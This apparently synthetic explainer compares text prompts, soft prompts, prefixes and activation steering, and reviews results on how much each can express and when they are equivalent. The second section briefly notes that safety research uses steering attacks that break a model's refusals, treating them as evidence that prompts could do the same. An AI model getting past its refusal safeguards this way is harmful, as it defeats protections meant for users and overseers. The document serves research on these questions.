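# When an activation intervention is equivalent to a text prompt, and why it matters for control

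## What are the ways to direct a model, and what would make two of them equivalent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. There are two ways to direct such a model without retraining it. The first is to write the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. The second is to overwrite or add to the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it runs. This requires white-box access, the ability to read and change the model's internals. Users of commercial chat services normally have text-only access. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) named the second approach activation engineering, and many later papers call it activation steering.

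Prompting and steering often get similar answers out of a model. Telling a model to be polite makes it polite, and so does adding a suitable vector to its activations. This similarity doesn't by itself show that a prompt could do whatever steering does. In safety research, a successful steering attack on a model's refusals is often treated as evidence that a prompt could break them too. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) object to this inference in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Whether the inference holds depends on the kind of intervention and on what counts as "the same".

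### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the token's embedding. To process a prompt, the model first looks up the embedding of each token.

From there the model keeps one running vector for each token position. A stack of layers (26 of them in Google's small Gemma-2-2B) updates these vectors in turn, and each layer adds its results to the vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is the residual stream. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set out a layer as two additions:

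$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Only the first step, attention, moves information between positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

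Attention happens in parallel units called heads. A head multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, and uses the results as weights:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

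Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The head's output $o$ is a weighted average of values. If the head attends to two positions with weights in the ratio 3 to 1, the output is three quarters of the first value plus one quarter of the second.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at position 5 don't depend on the text after it. The model can therefore store each position's keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. It first processes the whole prompt and fills the cache (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). During decode, it computes new vectors only for the newest token, and earlier tokens affect that token only through the cache.

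### Text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

Suppose a company wants its model to answer customers politely. With a text prompt, also called a hard or discrete prompt, it puts "Answer politely." before each customer's query. The company chooses only the tokens, and the model's weights determine every number computed from them.

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained input vectors that need not come from the embedding table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed such vectors in front of the embedded query and adjusted them by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, until the model gave the outputs they wanted. In their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. The company could train one on examples of polite answers, but nobody could type it into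 a chat window.

Some kinds of prompt fall between ordinary text and arbitrary vectors. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of opening sequence that differ only in the inputs they allow: real tokens, mixtures of tokens with weights that sum to one, combinations of tokens with any weights, and any vectors of the right length.

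A soft prompt still enters only at the model's input, and the model computes the activations at its positions in the higher layers. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) also removes that restriction by supplying trained keys and values directly to every attention layer, as if earlier tokens had left them in the cache. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of trainable parameters as $L \times n \times d$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ is the length of the prefix and $d$ is the size of each vector.

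### Steering vectors

Steering changes the vectors that the model has computed for existing tokens, without adding positions to the sequence. It usually does this by adding a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream at one layer: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$.

The usual way to obtain $v$ is to subtract averages. For politeness, a researcher would collect polite texts $D_+$ and curt texts $D_-$, run the model on each, record the residual stream at one chosen layer and position, and compute

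$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} h^{(\ell)}(y)$$

Subtracting is meant to cancel whatever the texts have in common and leave the politeness. Turner and colleagues took the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question with a different answer letter, so the two texts differed in a single token, and they recorded the activations at that token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages. Other researchers train $v$ by gradient descent, much as one trains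 a soft prompt.

The same vector $v$ can have different effects. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the change in the output probabilities depends on the vector $v$ is added to and on what the later layers do with the sum. For example, the politeness vector may make a neutral sentence courteous but do little to one that was already courteous.

Papers use the word "steering" for adding a vector at different token positions. Mishra and colleagues define it as adding the vector at all positions in both the prompt and the answer (full-sequence steering). Panickssery and colleagues add it only at positions after the user's prompt. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steer only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and none in the answer (prompt-position steering).

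| Intervention | What the person sets | Where it acts directly | Acts on generated tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | A choice of tokens | Added positions | No |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors | Added positions | No |
| Prefix | Keys and values in every attention layer | Added positions | No |
| Prompt-position steering | A vector added to the residual stream | Some or all prompt tokens | No |
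| Full-sequence steering | A vector added to the residual stream | Every prompt token and every generated token | Yes |

### Which kinds contain which

Every text prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors happen to be the embeddings of real tokens. Most vectors are not the embedding of any token, so many soft prompts match no text prompt. Every soft prompt placed at the front is also a prefix. The company can run the soft prompt through the model once, save the keys and values it produces in each layer, and load them in front of any query. The result is exactly the same as with the soft prompt, because those keys and values cannot depend on later text. Some prefixes match no soft prompt, since a prefix can set the keys in layer 20 to numbers that no input vector would have produced there.

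Li and Liang ranked the three in the same order of expressive power, and their results matched it. On a task of turning restaurant data into sentences, a full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, while the best version with trainable vectors only at the input scored 62.2.

The argument applies only when the prompt comes first. If the company writes "Answer politely." after the customer's query, the keys and values of those words depend on the query, so no single stored prefix can replace them.

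Prompt-position steering fits partly within this order. If the steered tokens belong to a fixed opening text, such as a system prompt that precedes every conversation, their altered keys and values are the same each time, and one could save them as a prefix. If they belong to the customer's query, the altered keys and values vary with the query. In both cases, the steering affects the later part of the answer only through the cache, and Bao and colleagues describe their method as an implicit edit of the cache. The first token of the answer can be an exception, because the model computes its probabilities from the residual stream at the last prompt position, which may be steered.

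Full-sequence steering is not a prefix at all. Let $F$ stand for the unmodified model's computation of the vector at position $i$ from the current token $s_i$ and the vectors before it. The two interventions then treat a generated token differently:

$$\text{with a prefix: } h_i = F(h_{<i}, s_i) \qquad\qquad \text{with steering: } h_i = F(h_{<i}, s_i) + \alpha v$$

With a prefix, the unmodified model processes every generated token, and only the stored history is unusual. Steering changes the activations at each new token, which also changes the keys and values stored for later tokens. For the same reason, Panickssery and colleagues' version of steering, which starts after the prompt, is not equivalent to a prefix.

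This does not make steering the most powerful method in the table. A steering vector for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B has roughly 2,000 numbers, and they are the same at every position. A prefix of length ten in that model has about half a million, by the textbook's count. Neither kind of intervention contains the other. The two formulas also leave open whether some prefix or text could produce the same result as a given vector in a different way.

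### Three senses of equivalence

"The same result" can mean three things, and the politeness vector gets a different answer under each.

State equivalence is the strictest kind. An intervention and a text prompt are state-equivalent if they produce the same internal vectors from the layer of the intervention through the last layer. Because the prompted run has extra tokens, the comparison has to match corresponding positions, so that the customer's query in one run is compared with the customer's query in the other, and likewise the answer. Mishra and colleagues, who use this sense of equivalence, call a state reachable if some text produces it in the unmodified model, and they prove that steered states almost surely are not reachable. Each activation that went into the politeness vector was reachable, since it came from running the model on a real text, but adding an average of such activations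 to another activation does not necessarily produce a reachable one.

Output equivalence requires only that two ways of directing a model produce the same next-token probabilities, exactly or within a stated error. Suppose that after "Where is my parcel?" the steered model gives the opening word "Certainly" a probability of 0.31, and the model with the text prompt gives it 0.27. The two are not exactly output-equivalent, but they might still be equivalent within an error of 0.05, if no other probability differs by more than that.

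Behavioural equivalence is the loosest kind, and requires only that the intervention and the prompt score alike on a stated measure over a set of queries. For example, *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) gives a politeness rubric, written for judging requests, that runs from −2 to +2 and counts a text as polite at +0.75 or above. If the steered and the prompted model both average +1.2 over 500 customer queries, they are behaviourally equivalent on that rubric. Even so, one may thank the customer where the other apologises. One may also get the delivery date wrong more often, which a politeness rubric does not measure.

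State equivalence implies output equivalence. The model applies a fixed function to the last layer's vector to get the next-token probabilities, so equal vectors give equal probabilities. If the vectors stay equal at every later position, whatever tokens come next, then every possible answer has the same probability in both runs.

Two interventions can produce the same output probabilities while leaving the model in different internal states. If two positions have identical keys in the model's last attention layer, any query gives them equal weights, so only the sum of their values affects the average. Values of 1 and 3 then have the same effect as values of 2 and 2, and an edit to the cache that swaps one pair for the other changes the model's internal numbers without changing any probability.

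Zhu and Zhu study an intermediate kind of equivalence. They ask when changing the vector of one existing token makes a single attention head give the same output as adding a prompt token. Under certain conditions an exact match exists, because one altered key and value can contribute the same amount to the head's output as the old token and the added one together. Their result assumes the rest of the context is fixed and applies to one layer at a time, so it doesn't establish state equivalence or output equivalence for the whole model.

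A text prompt and a steering vector can be nearly equivalent in behaviour while producing different activations. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) built a vector for answering in German and added it, at four layers of Gemma-2-2B, to the formatting tokens between an English query and the answer. The model then answered 90% of 30 queries in German. Akar next searched for 20 tokens of text to append to each query that would bring the activations at those formatting tokens as close as possible to the steered ones. With this text, the model answered 86.7% of the queries in German, one fewer than with steering. The activations moved closer to the target at first, but running the search past about 100 steps made little further difference, and they never matched exactly. Thirty queries is a small test, and German is an easy case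 because any user can simply ask for it.

### One prompt or many, exact or close, existing or found

Even with the sense fixed, a claim of equivalence can be stronger or weaker depending on what it allows the prompt to do.

A test of equivalence may require one prompt that works for all queries, or allow a new prompt for each. The politeness vector is the same for every customer, so the fair counterpart seems to be a single text for all customers. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the single prompt as standard practice. Allowing a separate text for each query is a much weaker requirement, because the prompt-writer can look at the query first. Akar's 86.7% came from a separate text for each query, while one text trained on 20 queries produced German for 73.3% of 30 new ones. The single text reached 96.7% on the new queries when another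 language model rewrote the half-finished text into readable prose and the search then continued from there, although the activations ended up no closer to the steered ones.

Whether a match must be exact matters most when comparing states. A model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so prompts can reach only finitely many states in a continuous space. A steering vector that wasn't chosen to reach one of those states is unlikely to do so exactly. A near miss could be good enough for every practical use, but Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tries to reduce the distance by training steering methods to imitate the activations that a prompt produces, and measures the error that remains.

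Small differences between the two models' outputs can add up over a long answer. Suppose their next-token probabilities differ by at most 0.001 at each step in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of tokens), whatever text has come before. The probability that a 200-token answer is polite then differs by at most 0.2, though the actual difference may be far smaller.

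The last distinction is between whether a prompt exists and whether anyone can find it. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. They conjecture that perhaps no prompt would elicit eloquent mathematics, since the model has never seen any, while steering might switch on both abilities at once. Even when a prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt of bounded length can bring a given model's error on a given task below a given level, even if the task has only one query and one answer. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem. However, the proof relies on transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so it gives little evidence of how hard the search is for a particular chat model and an ordinary request. A company that wants politeness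 can just write "Answer politely", but a researcher whose vector came out of an optimisation and matches no description in words has to search for a prompt.

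## How much can soft prompts and prefixes express?

The ranking of text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes doesn't show how far any of them can change a model. Researchers have proved that the right prefix can make some transformers compute almost any function. In experiments, however, prefixes failed to make a small transformer sort numbers in descending order. Both findings are easier to understand once we know what a prefix does inside a single attention head.

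### One attention head

A head outputs a weighted average of values. Suppose a prefix $P$ comes before the content $C$, meaning everything else the head can attend to. Let $Z_P$ be the sum of the attention weights on the prefix and $Z_C$ the sum on the content. Let $o_P$ be the average value of the prefix alone, and $o_C$ the average value of the content alone, which is the head's output without a prefix. With the prefix, the output becomes

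$$o = \frac{Z_C\,o_C + Z_P\,o_P}{Z_C + Z_P} = (1-\lambda)\,o_C + \lambda\,o_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_C}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this form in order to compare prefixes with other ways of adapting a frozen model.

For example, suppose two content tokens have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 5. Without a prefix, the head outputs (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2. A prefix of one position with weight 4 and value 10 takes half of the attention, so $\lambda$ = 0.5 and the output becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The content tokens' shares of attention fall from 75% and 25% to 37.5% and 12.5%, but their ratio stays 3 to 1.

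How far the prefix pulls the output depends on which token is attending, because the weights depend on that token's query. A second token might give the two content positions and the prefix a weight of 1 each. Then $\lambda$ is one third, and the prefix moves that token's output from 3 to about 5.3, a change of 2.3, compared with 4 for the first token. A steering vector, by contrast, adds the same amount at every position.

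A prefix with one position pulls every output toward the same point. With several positions, $o_P$ is a weighted average that can differ from query to query, so a longer prefix can pull in more directions. But Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found that attention split among the positions of trained prefixes in nearly the same proportions whatever the input was, so $o_P$ hardly varied.

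Their main theoretical result follows from the formula. Within one layer, a prefix adds a bias to the head's output, but it can't change how the content tokens attend to each other. If "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other word in a sentence, no prefix can make it attend more to a different one. Petrov and colleagues confirmed this in the first layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Soft prompts and text prompts placed at the front have the same limitation, because they are prefixes too.

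Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, including the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it could turn the 3-to-1 ratio into 1 to 3. A prefix can imitate this on one input. In the example, reversing the ratio gives an output of 4, as does adding a prefix with value 10 and $\lambda$ = 0.25. But if the next input has the same attention weights and the two values are swapped, reversed attention gives 2, while the prefix gives 5.5. A prefix can move the head's output to any number on a single input, if its value is large enough, but it is limited when it has to work for many inputs.

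A prefix also has no exact "off" setting. Attention weights are exponentials, so they are never zero, and any prefix takes some attention away from the content. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, outside degenerate cases, every prefix changes a head's output on some content. Setting the steering strength to zero, by contrast, restores the original model.

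### Deeper layers

The first layer's biased outputs become the second layer's inputs, where they change the queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's old output at position $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the old second-layer score between positions $i$ and $j$ (the logarithm of the attention weight). After adding a one-position prefix to the first layer, the score becomes

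$$s'_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j\,c + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,f(t_i) + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,g(t_j) + (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,s_{ij}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $f$ depends only on the attending token, and $g$ depends only on the token it attends to. A prefix in one layer can therefore change attention among content tokens in the next. For instance, $g$ might raise the score of every digit, so that later tokens attend more to digits. However, neither $f$ nor $g$ compares the two tokens with each other. If the second layer has no tendency to look for an earlier copy of the current token, these terms don't supply one. Fine-tuning can change the comparison itself.

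A full transformer also has MLPs, and dozens of layers in which such effects can build up. Li and colleagues prove the same one-layer result but add, "No network-level impossibility follows." Experiments on large language models support their caution. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly and still performed badly, so fixed attention patterns can't be the whole explanation. The paper points to a trade-off in $\lambda$. If the content has 1,000 tokens of weight 1 and the prefix has a total weight of 4, then $\lambda$ is 0.4% and the prefix does almost nothing. If the prefix is long enough to have a total weight of 4,000, $\lambda$ is 80% and the prefix takes most of the attention away from the content.

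It is also unclear how much more a prefix can express than a soft prompt in a deep model. Even when no soft prompt can produce a prefix's keys and values, some soft prompt might still produce the same outputs. Petrov and colleagues, like Li and Liang, assert that prefixes are strictly more powerful. Li and colleagues could prove this only for an example with one layer and one token, and they list the general case as open.

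### Old skills and new tasks

Petrov and colleagues then tested what prefixes could do in small transformers they had trained. The first, with one layer and one head, learned to sort sequences of ten digits into ascending order and got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. When they tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and a one-position prefix reached 0%. The model had learned to begin its answer by attending to the smallest digits, and it still did so with the prefix in place.

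A second model had four heads and learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Its training examples didn't indicate which task to perform, so without a prefix it completed each task about a quarter of the time. A one-position prefix could select any of the four, with accuracies from 90% to 98%. The heads could already do what each task required, so the bias only had to make the model favor one task.

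The third experiment used 12-position prefixes on a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks. One prefix taught the model to sort the digits and then add one to each, a combination absent from its training, with 93% accuracy. Another prefix reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. This counting task isn't hard for a transformer, since low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the model's weight matrices, reached 92% on it in a four-layer model with the same training. In that model, a prefix with exactly as many trainable numbers reached 0%.

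Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine skills a model learned in training, but may not be able to teach a skill that needs new attention patterns. The one-layer sorting failure is proven. The counting failure in the 40-layer model is weaker evidence, because training can fail to find a working prefix even when one exists. They also note that these are toy problems, and that large language models learn very complex behaviours in training. Most everyday requests, such as answering politely, use skills that a model trained on much of the internet already has.

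### Transformers built to be prompted

However, the same paper also shows that a soft prompt can produce more continuations than a text prompt of the same length. If a model always picks its most probable next token, a prompt of one text token can produce at most $V$ different continuations, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a soft prompt of one vector can produce any of the $V^N$ possible sequences of $N$ tokens. Each entry of the vector is the index of one desired token divided by $V$, and the transformer outputs the corresponding tokens in order.

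A second construction does this for answers that depend on a query. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token query. A one-token text prompt can select at most three of these assignments, while one soft-prompt vector can select any of them. The vector again acts as a lookup table, with one entry per query. This doesn't contradict the sorting experiment, because the attention pattern never has to change.

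The same gap is smaller in a real model. Petrov and colleagues tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations in a non-exhaustive search.

Several papers extend the lookup-table idea to prove universality. A transformer is universal under prompting if prompting can make it approximate any function in some broad class to within any given error. The class is usually the Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple $K$ of the change in the input.

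*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a soft prompt can make a specially designed transformer compute any function, once all inputs and outputs are rounded to a grid. The rounding leaves a finite number of possible functions. For a single number rounded to ten levels, each of the 10 possible inputs can map to any of 10 outputs, which gives 10¹⁰ functions. The network stores all of them, and the soft prompt is an index that selects one. The prompt must be long enough to give every function its own index, which here takes ten entries on the same grid.

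Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, reduced the built network to one attention layer with a single head, plus two MLP layers. They also state the prompt length explicitly. If errors are measured by adding up absolute differences, the number of soft-prompt vectors $n$ satisfies

$$n \;\ge\; L\left(\frac{2KdL}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dL}$$

where $L$ is the number of input tokens, $d$ is the size of each vector and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. Take two input tokens of two numbers each, with $K$ = 1 and an error of 0.1. The formula then gives 2 × 80⁴, or about 82 million vectors. The width of the MLP layers grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d(n+L)}$, which in this example is a number with more than 160 million digits.

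Hu and colleagues prove that a prompt of the length given by their formula is enough for their own network, where prompt vectors also lie on a grid. They call the formula a lower bound on prompt length, but the proof doesn't show that every transformer needs a prompt that long. The one-vector constructions by Petrov and colleagues show how much a single vector can hold when its entries are precise enough.

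In a follow-up, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov's group proved that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. For sequence-to-sequence functions, they used a transformer whose depth grows linearly with the sequence length. They also bounded the prefix length needed for a given precision. "Pretrained" in the title means that the weights stay fixed while the prefix varies. They proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text produces them.

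The required prompts can be impractically long. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports that one earlier construction needs a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two input-output pairs of size 2.

Universality doesn't require carefully designed weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves it for a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights, and describes a trade-off between the size of the prompt vectors, their number and the width of the network. Proofs for designed or random weights still don't cover a chat model, whose weights come from training on text. These theorems also don't carry over directly to text prompts, and Yu and colleagues prove that text prompts of reasonable length fall short of this kind of completeness.

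### Limits for a transformer whose weights are already fixed

Wang and colleagues also studied transformers whose weights are already fixed and can't be chosen to suit the task. For a single-layer transformer, they constructed two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit.

The prefix formula explains how this is possible. Suppose two queries end in the same token, and the head's output at that token must change in a particular way for each. The prefix's average value $o_P$ depends only on the prefix and the last token, so it is the same for both queries. By the formula, the new output lies on the straight line between the old output and $o_P$. So for both queries, the line from the old output through the required output must pass through the same $o_P$, somewhere beyond the required output.

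Suppose that values have two coordinates. For the first query, the old output is (0, 0) and the required output is (1, 0), so $o_P$ must lie further along the horizontal line at height 0. For the second query, the old output is (0, 1) and the required output is (1, 1), so $o_P$ must lie on the line at height 1. No point lies on both lines, so no choice of $o_P$ works for both queries. More prefix positions don't help, because they only give more ways of choosing $o_P$.

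Wang and colleagues prove that such a pair of examples exists for any single layer that meets certain conditions, chiefly that its attention matrices have full rank and that its MLP maps only a small set of inputs to the same output. They tested this on a small layer with ten-dimensional tokens. Beyond a certain length, adding vectors to the soft prompt stopped reducing the error, while LoRA fitted the same examples with an error below 10⁻¹⁰. They also show that, for any single layer, some sets of $n$ examples (with $n$ smaller than the vector size) require at least $n$ soft-prompt vectors.

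The result for deeper models needs a stronger assumption. If every attention block and every MLP block shrinks differences between inputs, the whole transformer is invertible, meaning two different inputs never produce the same output. No soft prompt can then make two different queries produce exactly the same answer. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on the size of the soft prompt, since large vectors can make attention more sensitive to its input. When the researchers trained a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, the prompt's norm kept growing until the training error levelled off, which fits the idea that soft prompts become more powerful as they grow.

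These proofs require the output vectors to match exactly. A chat model only has to give a suitable token the highest probability, and many different output vectors do that. An impossibility proof for exact vectors is therefore weak evidence that a soft prompt couldn't produce acceptable text.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* shows that the amount any transformer can memorise through its prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length and has a ceiling that no length can exceed. This seems to conflict with *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, which shows that a transformer of constant size can memorise $n$ input-output pairs of length $N$ with a prompt of about $\sqrt{nN}$ vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 pairs of length 10, that is about 100 vectors, and doubling the prompt would allow four times as many pairs. Both results can be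 true only if they measure memory differently or allow the model different things. One possible difference is the number of tokens the model generates before it finishes, which the second paper includes in its analysis.

### What trained models do with soft prompts

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) shows that a single input vector can be trained to make a language model reproduce a given text of up to 1,568 tokens. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector. The constructed transformer also reads its answer out of one vector, but the models in these experiments had ordinary trained weights.

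A one-token text prompt could never specify so much. But each set of vectors in these experiments stores one particular text. Making a model recite a passage is much easier than making it respond correctly to thousands of different queries, and the limits on prefixes come from the second task.

Early comparisons suggested that more freedom gives better results. Li and Liang found in 2021 that full prefixes did better than input vectors alone, and that longer prefixes did better up to about 200 positions for summarising and 10 for describing tables in words. Beyond those lengths, performance dropped slightly.

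Later results don't always follow this order. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) uses soft prompts to store a language model's past experience. Prefixes trained for the same purpose did worse overall, despite having more trainable parameters. Since prefixes can express anything soft prompts can, some prefix must have matched the best soft prompt. Training either didn't find it or found one that fitted the training data but did worse on the test. Expressiveness is therefore a poor guide to which kind of prompt will work better after training.

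Soft prompts can also produce effects that a few obvious phrases don't. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) trained soft prompts that changed how models judged syllogisms, and placed ordinary phrases in front of the same problems for comparison. The phrases sometimes changed individual answers, but they did not reproduce the way the soft prompts' effects transferred. Other text might still do so, since the comparison covered only those phrases.

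Genewein and colleagues give a clear example of how a trained model limits what a soft prompt can do. They worked with models trained to predict coin flips, where each training sequence came from a new coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then tried to adapt the models to sequences from only two kinds of coin. Soft prompts improved the predictions but could not make them optimal.

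Suppose the two coins land heads 20% and 80% of the time. After 20 heads in a row, an ideal predictor is almost sure that it has the 80% coin, so it predicts heads with probability 0.80, and further heads don't change this. An ideal predictor for uniform coins uses the rule (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which gives 21/22, or about 0.95, after the same 20 heads and keeps rising toward 1 with more. A prompt made of earlier flips can only add to the two counts. That can make the predictor start out confident about one particular coin, but no pair of counts represents the belief that the coin's probability of heads is either 20% or 80%.

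A soft prompt isn't restricted to real flips, so it might have pushed the network into a state that behaves like the two-coin predictor, but Genewein and colleagues found that it didn't. They explain that the prompt sets the model's internal state, while the trained weights determine how each new flip updates that state. Changing the weights can change the update rule too. Their experiment shows a limit for particular trained predictors, and they regard the size of the possible gains from soft prompts as an empirical question.

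### Can unrestricted input vectors reach any output?

The discussion so far covers cases where only the prompt can be changed. Someone who could freely choose every input vector, including those in the query's positions, could produce almost any final state.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies when a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. If each block of a network is surjective, so is the whole network, because one can work backwards from the desired output one block at a time. The paper shows that common building blocks are surjective for almost every choice of weights. One exception is an attention layer in which the matrix that produces the values is zero, since that layer outputs zero for every input.

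Because transformers add each layer's result to the residual stream, it is natural for a block to be surjective, meaning that every output can be reached from some input. In many models a block has the form $x + g(x)$, where $g$ first normalises its input and so can only produce results of limited size. Suppose $x$ is a single number and $g$ is continuous and always lies between −3 and 3. For any target $y$, the input $x = y - 3$ gives at most $y$, and $x = y + 3$ gives at least $y$, so some input between them gives exactly $y$. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to vectors of any dimension.

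This result is much narrower than the claim that a soft prompt can make a model say anything. It requires free vectors at every position, whereas a soft prompt leaves the embeddings of the user's query unchanged. The input vectors that produce a target output may not resemble any token's embedding, and they may differ for every target. The outputs are vectors in the residual stream, before any final normalisation. They have only a few thousand dimensions, so they can't set the scores of tens of thousands of tokens independently, and many probability distributions over the next token remain out of reach. The argument also relies on moving continuously between inputs, so it doesn't apply to text, which is made of discrete tokens.

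## What can text prompts alone make a fixed model do?

A prompt writer chooses tokens from a finite list, so we can count the options. This count gives the simplest limit on what text can do.

### Counting prompts

With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, there are $T^n$ prompts of length $n$. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, each prompt leads to one output for a given query, so prompts of length $n$ can produce at most $T^n$ different outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten-token prompts can produce at most 10⁵⁰ outputs. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token answers, so all the ten-token prompts together can produce at most one in 10⁵⁰ of them.

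We can also compare text with soft prompts by counting bits. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A soft-prompt vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so specifying one such vector exactly would take about 3,950 tokens of text.

Soft prompts are finite too, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that a soft prompt of $m$ vectors can't reach every answer of up to $n$ tokens once

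$$n > \frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln T}\; m$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a vector, $r$ is the largest size of an entry and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference the model can register. If each entry can take 65,536 distinct values, the limit is again about 3,950 tokens per vector. The limits that Meyer and colleagues measured on several models were within a factor of ten of the formula. Random sampling doesn't get around the bound. If greedy decoding can't produce an answer, then at some step another token is at least as probable as the required one, so the answer's total probability is at most 50%.

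These figures count distinguishable settings, most of which are useless. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers to 1,000 yes/no questions, so a researcher who wants to be able to choose any pattern will need a prompt of at least 61 tokens for some of them. But nearly all of these patterns look random, and a prompt of a few words is enough to request "no" to every question. Similarly, "Answer politely" may have much the same effect as a politeness vector with thousands of entries, because most small changes to the vector don't change the reply.

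Low capacity also makes a prompt tuned on sample queries more likely to work as well on new ones, because with fewer possible prompts there is less chance that one fits the sample by luck. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to guarantee similar performance on new queries grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and that no general guarantee can improve on this scaling. The guarantee is very conservative. For 20-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000, it takes about 195,000 samples to be 95% sure that the success rate on new queries is within ten percentage points of the rate on the sample.

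### Deciding whether a prompt exists

Counting shows that some outputs have no prompt that produces them, but it doesn't identify those outputs. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt can solve a given task is NP-complete. A task is a finite set of queries with required answers, and a prompt solves it if the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the required answer) is below a chosen threshold. The prompt's length may be at most polynomial in the length of the longest answer.

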